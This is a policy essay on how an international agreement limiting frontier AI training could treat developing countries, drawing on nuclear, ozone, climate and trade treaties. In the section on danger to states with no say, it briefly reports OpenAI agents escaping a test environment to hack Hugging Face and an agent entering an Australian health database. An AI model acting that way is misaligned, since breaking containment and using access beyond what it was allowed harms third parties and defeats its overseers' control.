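Non-nuclear states generally agree that the first promise has brought some results, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many of them with reactors, radiotherapy and crop research. They have long complained, however, about export controls. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed a group that set its own conditions for nuclear sales, and most developing countries had no part in writing them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India, which had never joined the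 treaty, thus gained access to trade that members had accepted full inspections to get.

The non-nuclear states are much harsher about disarmament. The United States and Russia have dismantled many thousands of warheads since the Cold War, but none of the five has given up its arsenal. Nine states now hold 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles, according to a Stockholm institute's estimate in News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning the weapons, largely out of frustration with Article VI, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

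Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a promise to negotiate in good faith, with no dates or quantities, so it is hard to show that a state has broken it. The ozone treaty gave every party a dated percentage cut, so anyone could see when a country had fallen behind. The non-nuclear states also gave up leverage. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. By extending it indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states lost the chance to withhold renewal until the five nuclear-weapon states did more.

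The nuclear treaty permanently gives the strongest states the looser duty, whereas the ozone treaty gave it to poorer states for a limited time. An AI agreement that let existing frontier developers continue under licence would resemble the nuclear treaty, even if it gave everyone else a grace period.

Defenders of the nuclear treaty would add that non-nuclear states benefit from it despite their unequal status. A non-nuclear state is safer if its neighbours also have no weapons, and nearly every country has stayed in. This shared benefit may be why the treaty has lasted. Still, India and Pakistan never signed, and both built weapons. India in particular has long called the treaty discriminatory, so both governments would distrust a similar offer on AI from the start.

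Pakistan now uses language close to Article IV's. On 24 November 2026, its UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of technological security must not block other countries' access, and that all states keep the right to use technology peacefully, according to a Turkish news report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. This right is harder to define for AI than for nuclear power. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring it, but a frontier model that helps design medicines may also help design a pathogen, and inspectors can't separate the two uses by measuring the model's file.

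### Sorting countries without a treaty

States can also create unequal access to AI without negotiating anything. In September Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the UN General Assembly that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*. Less than two months later, Washington's new licence requirements for chips covered Malaysia and four other states. The requirements exempted American companies, so a US firm could equip a data centre in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian firm could.

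Washington may have good reasons for the rule, but Malaysia has no vote on it, no end date for it and no body to appeal to. A treaty could provide all three. Governments that fear a hierarchy therefore have some reason to prefer a negotiated limit to the present arrangement. They also have reason for distrust, since the United States would have to give up the discretion it has just used.

### Binding the leaders hardest

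Supporters of limits answer that a cap on very large training runs stops only the few companies that can afford them. Those companies would have to give up runs they are already doing, while everyone else would lose the option of doing them in the future.

American policy offers some evidence against this charge. If limits mainly protected the leading country, one would expect that country to want them. Instead, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would refuse to join any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times reports. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had asked for binding safety measures before the session, and that neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea.

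*AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose firms train some of the most capable models, both asked the Security Council for international safety standards. A firm that is ahead may sincerely fear the technology and also benefit from rules that newcomers find expensive to meet. Altman conceded that the most important decisions could not be left to laboratories in San Francisco. Dar made a similar point but also objected to leaving them to a handful of capitals.

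Drafters could make the reply more convincing by requiring the leading states to stop first, on a published date, and having inspectors confirm that they had before any duty fell on a latecomer. This would be a stronger guarantee than any the non-nuclear states obtained.

### Danger to states with no say

A second reply is that latecomers face the risks whether or not they join the AI race. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia had no part in testing that agent. A poorer state with weaker computer security might not have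 noticed the intrusion.

These incidents are evidence that AI systems can cause harm across borders against their developers' wishes. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, which would justify stopping development, and Nigeria's scepticism on that point is not absurd. But the same Nigerian address named cyberattacks among the dangers that no nation can fully keep out with its own defences. A government that believes this has a reason to care how other countries build AI.

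Some of the earliest work on the subject from outside the main AI powers tried to show that such states can influence AI as well as be affected by it. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that research on catastrophic risk had wrongly treated countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil as marginal. Those governments' domestic decisions will matter if they build supercomputers able to train advanced models, or if developers elsewhere rent data centres on their territory. They will also matter if companies keep publishing model weights that local developers can adapt, or keep depending on workers there to rate models' answers during training. By 2023 India had deployed 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them among the world's 500 most powerful.

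Abungu and colleagues also examine the narratives governments use in negotiations. Many developing countries argued that a low-carbon transition would hinder their growth, and this affected climate talks. They raise the possibility of a similar narrative that highly capable AI is essential to development. Parts of this narrative appeared in September 2026, especially in Nigeria's address.

Pakistan's position shows the limit of defending AI restrictions by pointing to the danger. A country can accept that argument in full and still ask for a vote on the restrictions, and the greater the shared risk, the stronger its claim to one. The danger also weighs against long grace periods. If a badly controlled model threatens everyone, it does so wherever its developer is based, so a country that comes late to AI would find it hard to justify to its neighbours a right to build such models for ten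 more years.

### Access without building

For many countries the gains from AI come from using it. The World Bank argued in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they moved quickly on power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimated more modestly that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over ten years in the right circumstances. Both figures are forecasts and the first sounds extravagant, but a cap on frontier training would not worsen the shortages of electricity and trained people that the World Bank names.

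The cap would also leave room for much local work. Okolo and Raji complain that models trained mainly on Western data serve other regions badly. A team in Dhaka that wants a model fluent in Bengali medical terms can adapt an existing one with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Abungu and colleagues warn that adapting powerful open models could produce dangerous systems, so inspectors could not ignore such work entirely. But most of it would fall far below any sensible threshold.

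This reply doesn't answer Wagner's objection to being a mere user. A country that rents its AI depends on a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's goodwill, and it has little say in what the model will refuse to do. A guarantee of supply would reduce the danger of a cut-off, but the country would still be a user. Whether that is an injustice or the ordinary condition of buying aircraft and medicines from abroad is a disagreement about sovereignty that economic forecasts will not resolve.

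### What a grace period would answer

A grace period addresses the claim that the hierarchy would last by setting a date after which every party has the same duty. The nuclear treaty sets no such date. A drafter offering a grace period could truthfully tell Pakistan that the restrictions will never bind weak states more tightly than strong ones.

Equal duties do not guarantee equal positions, though. An agreement might bind the leading states to a cap of 10²⁵ operations from the start and give developing countries a ten-year delay. A state with no large data centre, unreliable power and no lender willing to finance either could lawfully exceed the cap during the delay but would lack the means to do so. When the delay ended, it would take on the same duty as the United States, still without a large data centre. If the leaders had kept the models they had built before the cap, the hierarchy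 that critics warn of would take hold ten years later, with the poorer state's consent.

Developing countries benefited from the ozone treaty's grace period because they could replace what they gave up. Factories switched to other coolants, and people went on buying refrigerators. A state that gives up training its own frontier model can replace it only with access to somebody else's, unless the best models below the cap are good enough. A delay in AI limits is therefore most useful to a country that can use it to develop things it may keep afterwards, such as engineering skills, power plants and models under the cap. A grace period alone would help few countries do that.

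A grace period would help India and might be enough to make a limit tolerable. It would do less for Bangladesh, whose stated needs are affordable access and skills, and nothing for Barbados, which asked to help write the rules. It would partly address Pakistan's objections, easing its complaint about restrictions but not its complaint about who decides.

Drafters could address the second complaint by borrowing a device from the early years of the nuclear treaty. The whole limit would expire after a fixed term unless a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones voted to renew it. States with no frontier developer would then have leverage over the leading states at a known date, and could check whether the promised chips and access had arrived. The risk is that companies might stockpile chips and prepare large training runs to start when the limit expired, and a single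 failed vote would end the limit for everyone at once. A renewal vote with a long notice period would reduce these risks, but governments that want a permanent halt would probably still refuse the arrangement.

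## Sorting duties by whether a state makes, hosts or uses advanced AI

A grace period has to delay some particular duty, and an AI agreement could contain at least five:

- a limit on very large training runs
- a register of advanced AI chips, with customs checks to keep it accurate
- inspection of data centres
- reports of serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers
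- rules for AI products in everyday use, such as safety tests or labels on AI-generated video

The ozone treaty also imposed several duties, and Article 5 delayed only some of them. Developing countries could postpone the freeze and the cuts, but they still had to report their production, imports and exports every year and observe the restrictions on trade with non-members. The duties they kept were cheaper, and without them nobody could have known how much of the controlled substances each country was using.

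For AI, the sensible arrangement is nearly the reverse. It makes sense to delay a duty if a poor state would find it expensive now and the other parties can wait for it. In most countries, some of the administrative work meets both conditions, but a limit on training would not be expensive, and the other parties can't wait for it.

How burdensome a duty is depends on what a state does with AI. Producer states train frontier models or make advanced AI chips, and the United States and China do both. Host states, such as Malaysia, have large AI data centres but no frontier developer. User states, the largest group, use advanced AI without producing or hosting it. A country can change groups quickly. If a foreign company rented enough chips in Malaysia to train a frontier model there, Malaysia would become a producer while the training lasted. Drafters would therefore do better to attach each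 duty to an activity than to a fixed list of countries, whatever test they use to decide which countries get extra time.

### The limit on training

A limit on frontier training costs most low-income states almost nothing today beyond passing a law, whereas giving up CFCs in 1990 would have been expensive for a poor country whose households were starting to buy refrigerators.

The other parties could lose a lot if such a state were exempt. A developer whose own government had forbidden a large training run could carry it out in the exempt state with its own money, chips and engineers, so the state's poverty would be no obstacle. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, and a company installs 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chips would reach the limit in 28 hours and could complete a run a hundred times larger in under four months. At 2025 prices, the chips would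 cost about $300 million, which many companies could afford.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites data showing that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that a gigawatt site would take 12 months under the fastest plan. A ten-year delay would leave time to build such a site and replace its chips more than once.

Parties to the ozone treaty could tolerate exemptions because the damage from CFCs was roughly proportional to the quantity. A country of 10 million people using its full 0.3 kilograms a head would have consumed 3,000 tonnes a year, when the world was making about a million tonnes. But an AI model trained in one exempt state could be copied and run anywhere, and people who fear losing control of AI think one sufficiently capable model might be enough for that to happen. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal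 between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

A haven could also break up the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but suggests a likely example would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and they could hardly claim that about an exemption they wrote themselves, so the leading states would probably insist on an express right to leave at short notice. Finke recommends four months, to match the fastest construction time. A grace period on training could therefore make the whole agreement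 easier to abandon.

Producer states could reduce the danger by forbidding their own companies to exceed the limit anywhere. Only local developers and companies willing to move abroad would then use a state's exemption. The ban depends on producer governments policing their companies' foreign subsidiaries and contractors. It would also not cover a local developer that bought foreign expertise.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous frontier training is. A government that shares Nigeria's doubts about the danger would see a large foreign data centre as welcome investment. But it would object to having any limit at all, so a delay for poor states alone would not resolve its objection.

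### Whether a delay gives back the lost option

A state that gives up nothing today by promising to limit training may give up something later, because training is likely to become cheaper. This is a fair objection to a permanent limit, but delaying the limit by ten years would do little to address it.

Suppose the freedom to train above the limit would be worth $50 million a year to a country from the year it first has the power, chips and engineers to do so. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent limit has these costs in today's money:

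| Country is first able to train | Cost of a permanent limit | Value returned by a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | $823 million | $209 million |
| Year 15 | $505 million | nothing |

The amounts are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. With the delay, a country that is nearly ready recovers about a quarter of its loss, while one that is further behind recovers nothing.

A poor state could still profit from the delay by selling foreign developers the use of its exemption. This might earn it far more than any model it developed itself, but the other parties want to prevent such sales.

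Other measures would serve the state better. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's technical body approve runs above the limit for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, though the United States or China could veto an approval. Drafters could reserve some of these approvals, or time on a jointly run facility, for states with no frontier developer. A limit that expires unless the parties renew it would also protect the option in later years, when a latecomer might use it.

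### Registering chips and opening data centres

Most user states would have very few chips to register. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites figures that place less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers in Africa. The main task for many governments would be to establish that no unregistered chips had entered the country, which requires trained customs officers, company records and staff to follow up discrepancies.

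Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days from the treaty's start to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Each party would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval. A state with a slow customs service and no experience of tracking electronics would struggle to do this in four months.

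Scher and colleagues think authorities can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Since detection gets harder as clusters shrink, a drafter could require states to register large clusters at once but give poorer states longer to register small ones.

The training limit determines how small a cluster has to be before its registration can safely wait. Let C be the limit in operations, s the number of operations a chip sustains per second, and t the number of seconds an unregistered cluster might run before someone finds it. The number of chips needed to reach the limit is

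n = C ÷ (s × t)

With s at 10¹⁵ and t at one year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), a limit of 10²⁴ gives n of about 32 chips, which cost roughly $1 million. A limit of 10²⁶ gives about 3,200 chips, which cost roughly $100 million. Under the higher limit, a poor state could reasonably have several years to register clusters of a few hundred chips. Under the lower limit, almost no cluster worth registering could be given that delay. The value of n also needs a safety margin, since someone might link several small clusters.

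Scher and colleagues mention a similar staging for all countries. Data centres with more than 100,000 chips would have ten days to register and move under monitoring, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller ones would follow. Because user states have mostly small clusters, this would give them more time without anyone having to decide who counts as a developing country. Scher and colleagues left staging out of their text because it gives governments and companies more opportunity to hide chips.

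Inspections place no burden on a user state that has no large data centre. They do burden host states, though little of that burden is financial, at least under the Scher draft, where members of the Executive Council would pay the treaty body's budget. A host state gives up some control over who enters its buildings and sees its customers' work, and its data-centre companies may worry that clients will prefer a country without inspectors.

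Other parties could not safely let a host delay admitting inspectors, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one, and nobody outside the building can reliably tell which. Scher and colleagues would require chips to stay switched off wherever inspectors could not verify their use. A host that was slow to admit inspectors would therefore lose the use of its chips rather than gain a grace period.

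Their draft does vary the method of inspection. More sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners, which they expect intelligence agencies and armed forces to want. They concede that states may see this as unfair. It would chiefly benefit powerful governments with secret computing sites, while a commercial data centre in Malaysia would get a full inspection. A fairer draft would offer reduced physical access to any site where the monitoring equipment gave the same assurance.

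### Reporting incidents and regulating products

Reporting an incident costs little once someone has noticed it, but noticing one is expensive because a government needs computer security staff who can recognise an attack by an AI agent. Many poor states have few of them. An agreement could therefore require every party to report known incidents from the first day, but give poorer states several years to set up an office that looks for them.

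The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which the World Internet Conference cites as a model for sharing warnings about AI, separate the duty to report from the duty to build capacity. Under the 2005 version, states must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international health emergency, but they had five years to develop the surveillance and response capacity that helps them find such events.

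Waiting for those offices would still be risky for the other parties, since an AI agent might operate for weeks from servers in a country where nobody was monitoring them. They could reduce the risk by sending their own specialists to help, and would probably want to for their own protection.

The case for delay is strongest for rules on AI products. The World Internet Conference wants governments to set up testing and certification for high-risk AI, coordinate the regulators involved and monitor systems throughout their use. A state that did all this at once would have to hire engineers and lawyers it may also need in its hospitals and tax office. Local firms, most of which are small in these countries, would also face costs.

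If a state that only uses advanced AI delayed its rules, most of the harm would stay inside its borders. A hiring program that discriminated against women in Dhaka, for example, would hurt applicants in Dhaka. This makes delay acceptable to other governments, but it also leaves the state's own citizens unprotected for longer. Some product rules should start at once because the harm they address crosses borders. A gang in a country without rules can send faked voice messages to pensioners anywhere, so the state should cooperate with foreign police on fraud before it has a full product regulator.

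### Production and consumption in the ozone treaty

The ozone treaty set separate limits on the production and consumption of each group of chemicals. If it had limited only consumption, a country could have kept its factory at full output by exporting everything, because the treaty's formula subtracts exports. Limiting only production would have put the whole burden on countries with factories and left the rest free to buy CFCs from non-members.

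Under the Montreal Protocol, a country with no CFC factory accepted ceilings on both production and consumption but had only imports to cut. The production ceiling required no change from it, much as a limit on training advanced AI would now require none from a state that only uses it. Developing countries could delay both ceilings, so a country such as India could keep making CFCs for its own needs, and even make more, for years after richer states had begun to cut.

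In an AI agreement, training corresponds roughly to production and the use of models to consumption. Drafters could borrow the separation and give poorer states more time to comply with the rules on use, but no extra time for the limit on training. The comparison is looser for host states. A CFC factory counted towards the production of the country it stood in, whoever owned it. A training run can involve a company in one country, an engineer in another and chips in a third, and all three governments may say that somebody else is responsible. The limit on training therefore needs a rule like the one in Scher and colleagues' restrictions on AI research, which makes each state responsible for the part that happens under its jurisdiction.

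### Drafts that bind every state alike

No government has adopted either of the most detailed treaty drafts, and neither delays a duty for poorer states.

The Scher draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations for every party, and a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. For runs above 10²², a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² in about a week, so a university in Nairobi that trained a mid-sized model on local languages might need approval from both countries' inspectors.

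Other parties could recommend amendments, but only the Executive Council could vote on them. Each would also have to assign a domestic agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and penalise forbidden research. A user state would spend little beyond the cost of the agency and the customs work, but it would give up much of its influence. Taiwan poses another problem for the draft because it makes most advanced AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

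The older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), uses the same figure of 10²⁴ but covers much more than training. Each party would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above that threshold. On a plain reading, that includes models people already use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. Hospitals and schools in a user state would have to give up all of these models, even though the state had trained none.

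A delay for user states makes far more sense under Miotti's draft, because its ban, like a cut in CFC consumption, takes away something poor countries have begun to rely on. These countries could keep using existing models for some years while developers produced good models below the limit. The objection is that a model too dangerous to use in Paris is also dangerous in Dakar. To address this, the delay could cover only models that had been in wide use without serious incident.

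Miotti would also have each state regulate systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, with safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Each state would also have to regularly test an emergency plan for halting dangerous development. A user state could fairly ask for time to do this. In return, the parties would promise only to cooperate in good faith on sharing AI's benefits, with no sums or dates, so the offer has the same weakness as the disarmament promise in the nuclear treaty.

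### Proposals to differentiate

The World Internet Conference objects that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence on decisions. It proposes sharing responsibility according to a country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and the people and countries affected would have a right to supervise them.

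The proposal cites two precedents. Under the climate-law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states share a duty, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its capacity. World Trade Organization rules on special and differential treatment give developing countries more time to comply and lighter commitments. The trade rules are closer to a grace period. The climate principle also takes fault into account, which would put most of the burden on producer states because they created the risks.

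The World Internet Conference does not name dates, thresholds or the countries that would qualify, so negotiators would have to settle the hardest questions before turning its proposal into treaty articles. It also warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could become a global risk, which it calls the "barrel effect" because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. This warning is in tension with the call for differentiated duties, but sorting the duties removes much of the conflict, because the barrel effect applies strongly to training and large data centres and weakly to most rules for products.

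In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that an international organisation certify whether a state's oversight of AI meets agreed standards. Members could refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and refuse to export chips to those states. This would put pressure on weak regulators, but a user state with little AI of its own could lose export markets because it lacked officials to prepare for the assessment. Certifiers could avoid this by asking such a state for much less at first, perhaps a ban on large training runs and a commitment to report incidents. They could add requirements if it became a host.

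The table applies this reasoning to each duty. It assumes an agreement that limits new training and leaves existing models in use.

| Duty | Producer states | Host states | User states | Delay possible? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on frontier training | Stop runs they are already doing | Refuse runs by foreign developers | Give up a future option | No | One exempt state could become a haven within months |
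| Register of large chip clusters | Register chips from the factory onwards | Register existing data centres | Usually have nothing to register | No | Large clusters are easy to find and could break the limit quickly |
| Register of small clusters, full customs checks | Can afford to start at once | Need some new staff | Need training, staff and records | Yes, if the training limit is high enough | The search is expensive, and small clusters take years to reach a high limit |
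| Data-centre inspection | Admit inspectors to frontier sites | Bear much of the burden | Usually have no site to inspect | No | Outsiders cannot reliably tell training from ordinary use |
| Reporting known incidents | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | No | A report costs little and other states may need the warning |
| Office to detect incidents | Mostly have the staff | May need help | Need money and specialists | Yes, with outside help | Staff are scarce, and other states can cover part of the gap |
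| Rules for AI products | Regulate their own developers | Regulate local products | Need a new regulator | Yes, except for cooperation on fraud | Most of the harm from waiting stays at home |

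## Deciding who qualifies and when they stop qualifying

If an AI agreement gives some countries extra time to register small chip clusters, staff an incident office or regulate products, its drafters have to specify which countries qualify and when the extra time ends for a country that no longer needs it. Lawyers use the term graduation for a country's loss of special treatment once it no longer meets the test for it. Under existing treaties, it has been much easier to admit countries to special treatment than to graduate them.

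### Five ways to draw the line

Existing agreements offer five models:

| Method | Who gets special treatment | Who benefited unexpectedly | How a country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration (World Trade Organization) | Any member that calls itself developing | Singapore and South Korea | It says it will stop claiming the benefits |
| Fixed list (Kyoto Protocol) | Every party outside Annex I | South Korea and Mexico, after joining the OECD | The parties amend the list, with the country's consent |
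| List plus a number (Article 5 of the ozone treaty) | Listed developing countries below 0.3 kg a head | Rich states that cut their use and then qualified | It asks to leave |
| UN criteria with regular review (least developed countries) | Countries with low income, weak human assets and high vulnerability | Equatorial Guinea, after it found oil | It passes the exit thresholds and the UN sets a date |
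| Self-set pledges (Paris Agreement) | Every party, since each writes its own target | Russia | There is no status to leave, but each pledge should go further than the last |

The World Trade Organization has no definition of a developing country, so members declare their own status. Other members can challenge a country's use of a particular benefit, but there is no list of developing countries from which to remove it. In 2019, under pressure from the United States, Singapore and South Korea said they would not claim special treatment in future negotiations, though they kept the benefits they already had. Self-declaration avoids an initial argument over who qualifies, but in an AI agreement it would let a state with a frontier developer claim a grace period by calling itself a developing country.

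The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for states in Annex I of the 1992 climate convention. These were roughly the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of richer economies, and the former communist countries of Europe. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither took on a target. The parties added several countries to Annex I in 1997, including Croatia, the Czech Republic and Monaco, but UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention* notes that each country concerned had approved. If countries can be added only with their consent, most of those that benefit from being off the list will stay off it. This can also discourage other countries from joining the agreement. Months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period,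 and the United States never ratified the Protocol.

Of the five methods, only the one for least developed countries can remove a country that has not asked to leave. A committee of independent experts reviews the UN list every three years. A country usually has to pass the exit thresholds on two of the three criteria at two reviews in a row, though a high enough income alone is sufficient. The General Assembly then sets a departure date, normally three years later. The process is slow, and governments can extend it. Equatorial Guinea's income per head was far above the threshold, but its health and schooling were weak, and it stayed on the list until 2017. In December 2004 the Assembly decided that the Maldives should graduate, but a tsunami devastated the islands six days later, and the country stayed on the list until 2011. In 2021 the Assembly gave Bangladesh five years to prepare and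 set its departure for 24 November 2026.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. In 2020 Russia pledged to keep its 2030 emissions at or below 70 per cent of the 1990 level. Its emissions had already fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia could meet the pledge while emitting more. Self-set pledges would be dangerous for a limit on AI training, because one country's lax pledge could make it a haven, but they might be good enough for rules on AI products.

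### Getting into Article 5

Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) lists the 130 countries that the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to treat as developing at their first meeting. They added Turkey two years later. In 1992 a working group advised against adopting criteria for "developing country", and the parties chose to consider each new application individually, as UNEP's *Decision IV/7* records. Most applications came from former Soviet republics, including Georgia, Moldova and Armenia, according to the titles in UNEP's *Decisions on definitions and classification*.

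The parties used this freedom when they accepted South Africa's 1997 application for developing-country status. UNEP's *Decision IX/27* lists their grounds: other international bodies and environmental treaties already treated South Africa as developing, and it had consumed less than 0.3 kilograms a head when it joined. Because South Africa had already complied with the rich countries' schedule, it had to promise not to go back to substances it had phased out, and not to ask the Multilateral Fund to pay for commitments developed countries had made before the decision.

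Listed countries still had to prove they were under the limit. UNEP's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (September 1993) named nine developing countries that the treaty's secretariat had classified as outside Article 5: Bahrain, Brunei, Cyprus, Kuwait, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. These states had to follow the rich countries' schedule and pay into the Multilateral Fund.

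All nine had to end their CFC consumption by 1996, so they would soon drop below 0.3 kilograms a head. Because developing countries could still qualify for the delay until 1999, a country could comply with the strict rules, then qualify for the lenient ones and legally start using CFCs again. The secretariat asked the nine whether they would do so. It also reported an estimate that phasing out consumption in these countries would cost the Fund about $450 million if they became eligible for help, and that closing South Korea's factories would cost another $186 million.

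The parties settled the matter in 1994 with a compromise in UNEP's *Decision VI/5*. A reclassified country could use the rest of its ten-year grace period, and nobody would ask it to pay into the Fund, but the parties urged it not to seek money for its national programme. This separated the grace period from the funding, which Article 5 had joined, so a country that didn't need the money could still take the extra time to comply.

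### Proving the number

Because status depended on reported consumption, governments had reason to report late or revise their figures. In 1991 Jordan said the data it had submitted, which put it over the limit, were wrong. The parties gave it time to correct them, and it qualified. The secretariat thought this should be the last such exception.

Bahrain and Malta benefited even more from submitting data late. In 1993 both submitted figures that put them below the limit for 1991, and UNEP's *Decision V/4* moved them into Article 5 from that year. Malta had paid its 1991 to 1993 contributions to the Fund, about $28,000, while Bahrain had paid none of the $69,000 it owed. The next year's rules cancelled unpaid contributions for the years covered by a country's reclassification but did not mention refunds, so Bahrain gained from not having paid.

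According to a delegate in UNEP's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994), 34 countries had only temporary status by July 1994 because they had not supplied full data. One delegate suggested treating persistent non-reporters as if they had left the treaty, and suspending trade with them. Under a milder compromise in 1994, temporary status would last two years, with one extension of up to two more for countries that had asked the treaty's committees for help. A country would lose the status if it had not reported its base-year data a year after the Fund approved the country's national programme, unless the parties decided otherwise. Governments could still correct their figures, but a correction would no longer change their classification for the year it covered.

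An AI agreement would have a harder problem with data, because one of the duties it could delay, keeping a register of small clusters, would supply the figures needed to decide which countries qualify for the delay. Drafters could instead have the few companies that make advanced chips report how many they have shipped to each country. These reports would give a rough total for each country before its customs service could count the chips itself, though they would miss smuggled and resold chips.

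### Why the per-head limit favoured large countries

The per-head limit that left India so much room left China even more, since it had about 1.1 billion people in 1990:

0.3 kg × 1.1 billion = 330 million kg = 330,000 tonnes

Industrialised countries consumed 971,342 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, by the treaty's weighted count, according to Down To Earth's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992). The treaty allowed China to consume about a third of that amount. China's limit also covered halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and it equalled 28 per cent of the industrialised countries' combined CFC and halon consumption.

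Singapore had about 3 million people, so its allowance was 900 tonnes, which a few air-conditioner factories could use up. Singapore lost its grace period for exceeding that allowance, which was less than 0.1% of the industrialised countries' use. A per-head test is strictest for small states with a lot of trade and leaves large states the most room to grow, regardless of how much either damages the ozone layer.

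The test still has a moral justification. If everyone has an equal claim to refrigeration, a country with 1.1 billion people should be allowed more coolant than one with 3 million. The same reasoning applies to chips used to answer patients' questions or translate schoolbooks. But it applies badly to chips that could train a dangerous model, because the danger depends on how many chips a developer can use together, and a larger population does not reduce it.

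### The rich members that stayed

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol sets a consumption limit for qualifying as a developing country, but has no rule for countries that grow rich. The limit is also enforced leniently. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/15*, when a developing country exceeds it, the parties consider its case at its request, and a committee seeks an amicable solution that can include money and a schedule for cuts. Once CFCs were phased out, every country was well under the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, so it could no longer exclude anyone.

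In 1993 the parties noted that South Korea, Singapore, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were over the limit and outside Article 5. All four, along with Qatar, were on a list of Article 5 parties in US regulations as of March 2014, which FindLaw reproduces. The countries that left Article 5 asked to be removed. Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia all did so between 2000 and 2013, when they were joining the European Union or had recently joined. The EU had stricter ozone rules, so the extra time had lost most of its value to them. Cyprus, for example, took on full duties from 2005 under UNEP's *Decision XVII/2*.

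In 2023 the United States proposed reclassifying China, the first time a government had nominated another, and some delegates saw this as a slippery slope, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). EU officials discussed the proposal in emails now in the online archive ToxicDocs (2023). A French finance official wrote that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had kept Article 5 status on the understanding, never formally decided, that they would not apply to the Fund. German officials pointed out that Chile, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had left the OECD's list of aid recipients but remained in Article 5. A Finnish official believed Singapore and South Korea had changed their status voluntarily, which does not match the 2014 list. This disagreement over countries' status among officials who followed the treaty closely suggests that informal practice had drifted far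 from the text.

Polish officials argued that a whole group of countries no longer deserved developing-country status, judging by an index of income, health and education. But they thought it would be extremely difficult to make these countries follow the rich countries' schedule, so they suggested withdrawing only the money. This seems right as a matter of bargaining, because a government can more easily give up a grant it hardly uses than tell its factories that their deadline is now ten years earlier.

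### Testing the candidates on six countries

An AI agreement could sort countries by income, chips per person, total chips, or the AI activity inside their borders. These measures produce very different groups.

To apply them, one needs to know how many advanced chips each country has, and nobody publishes a full count. A 2026 column in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, puts Africa and Latin America together at less than 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity and says only 32 countries host advanced AI data centres, but it gives no source. Governments have disclosed some figures:

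- India's government said in late 2025 that a national programme had gathered about 38,000 chips for local developers and researchers. Private companies hold more.
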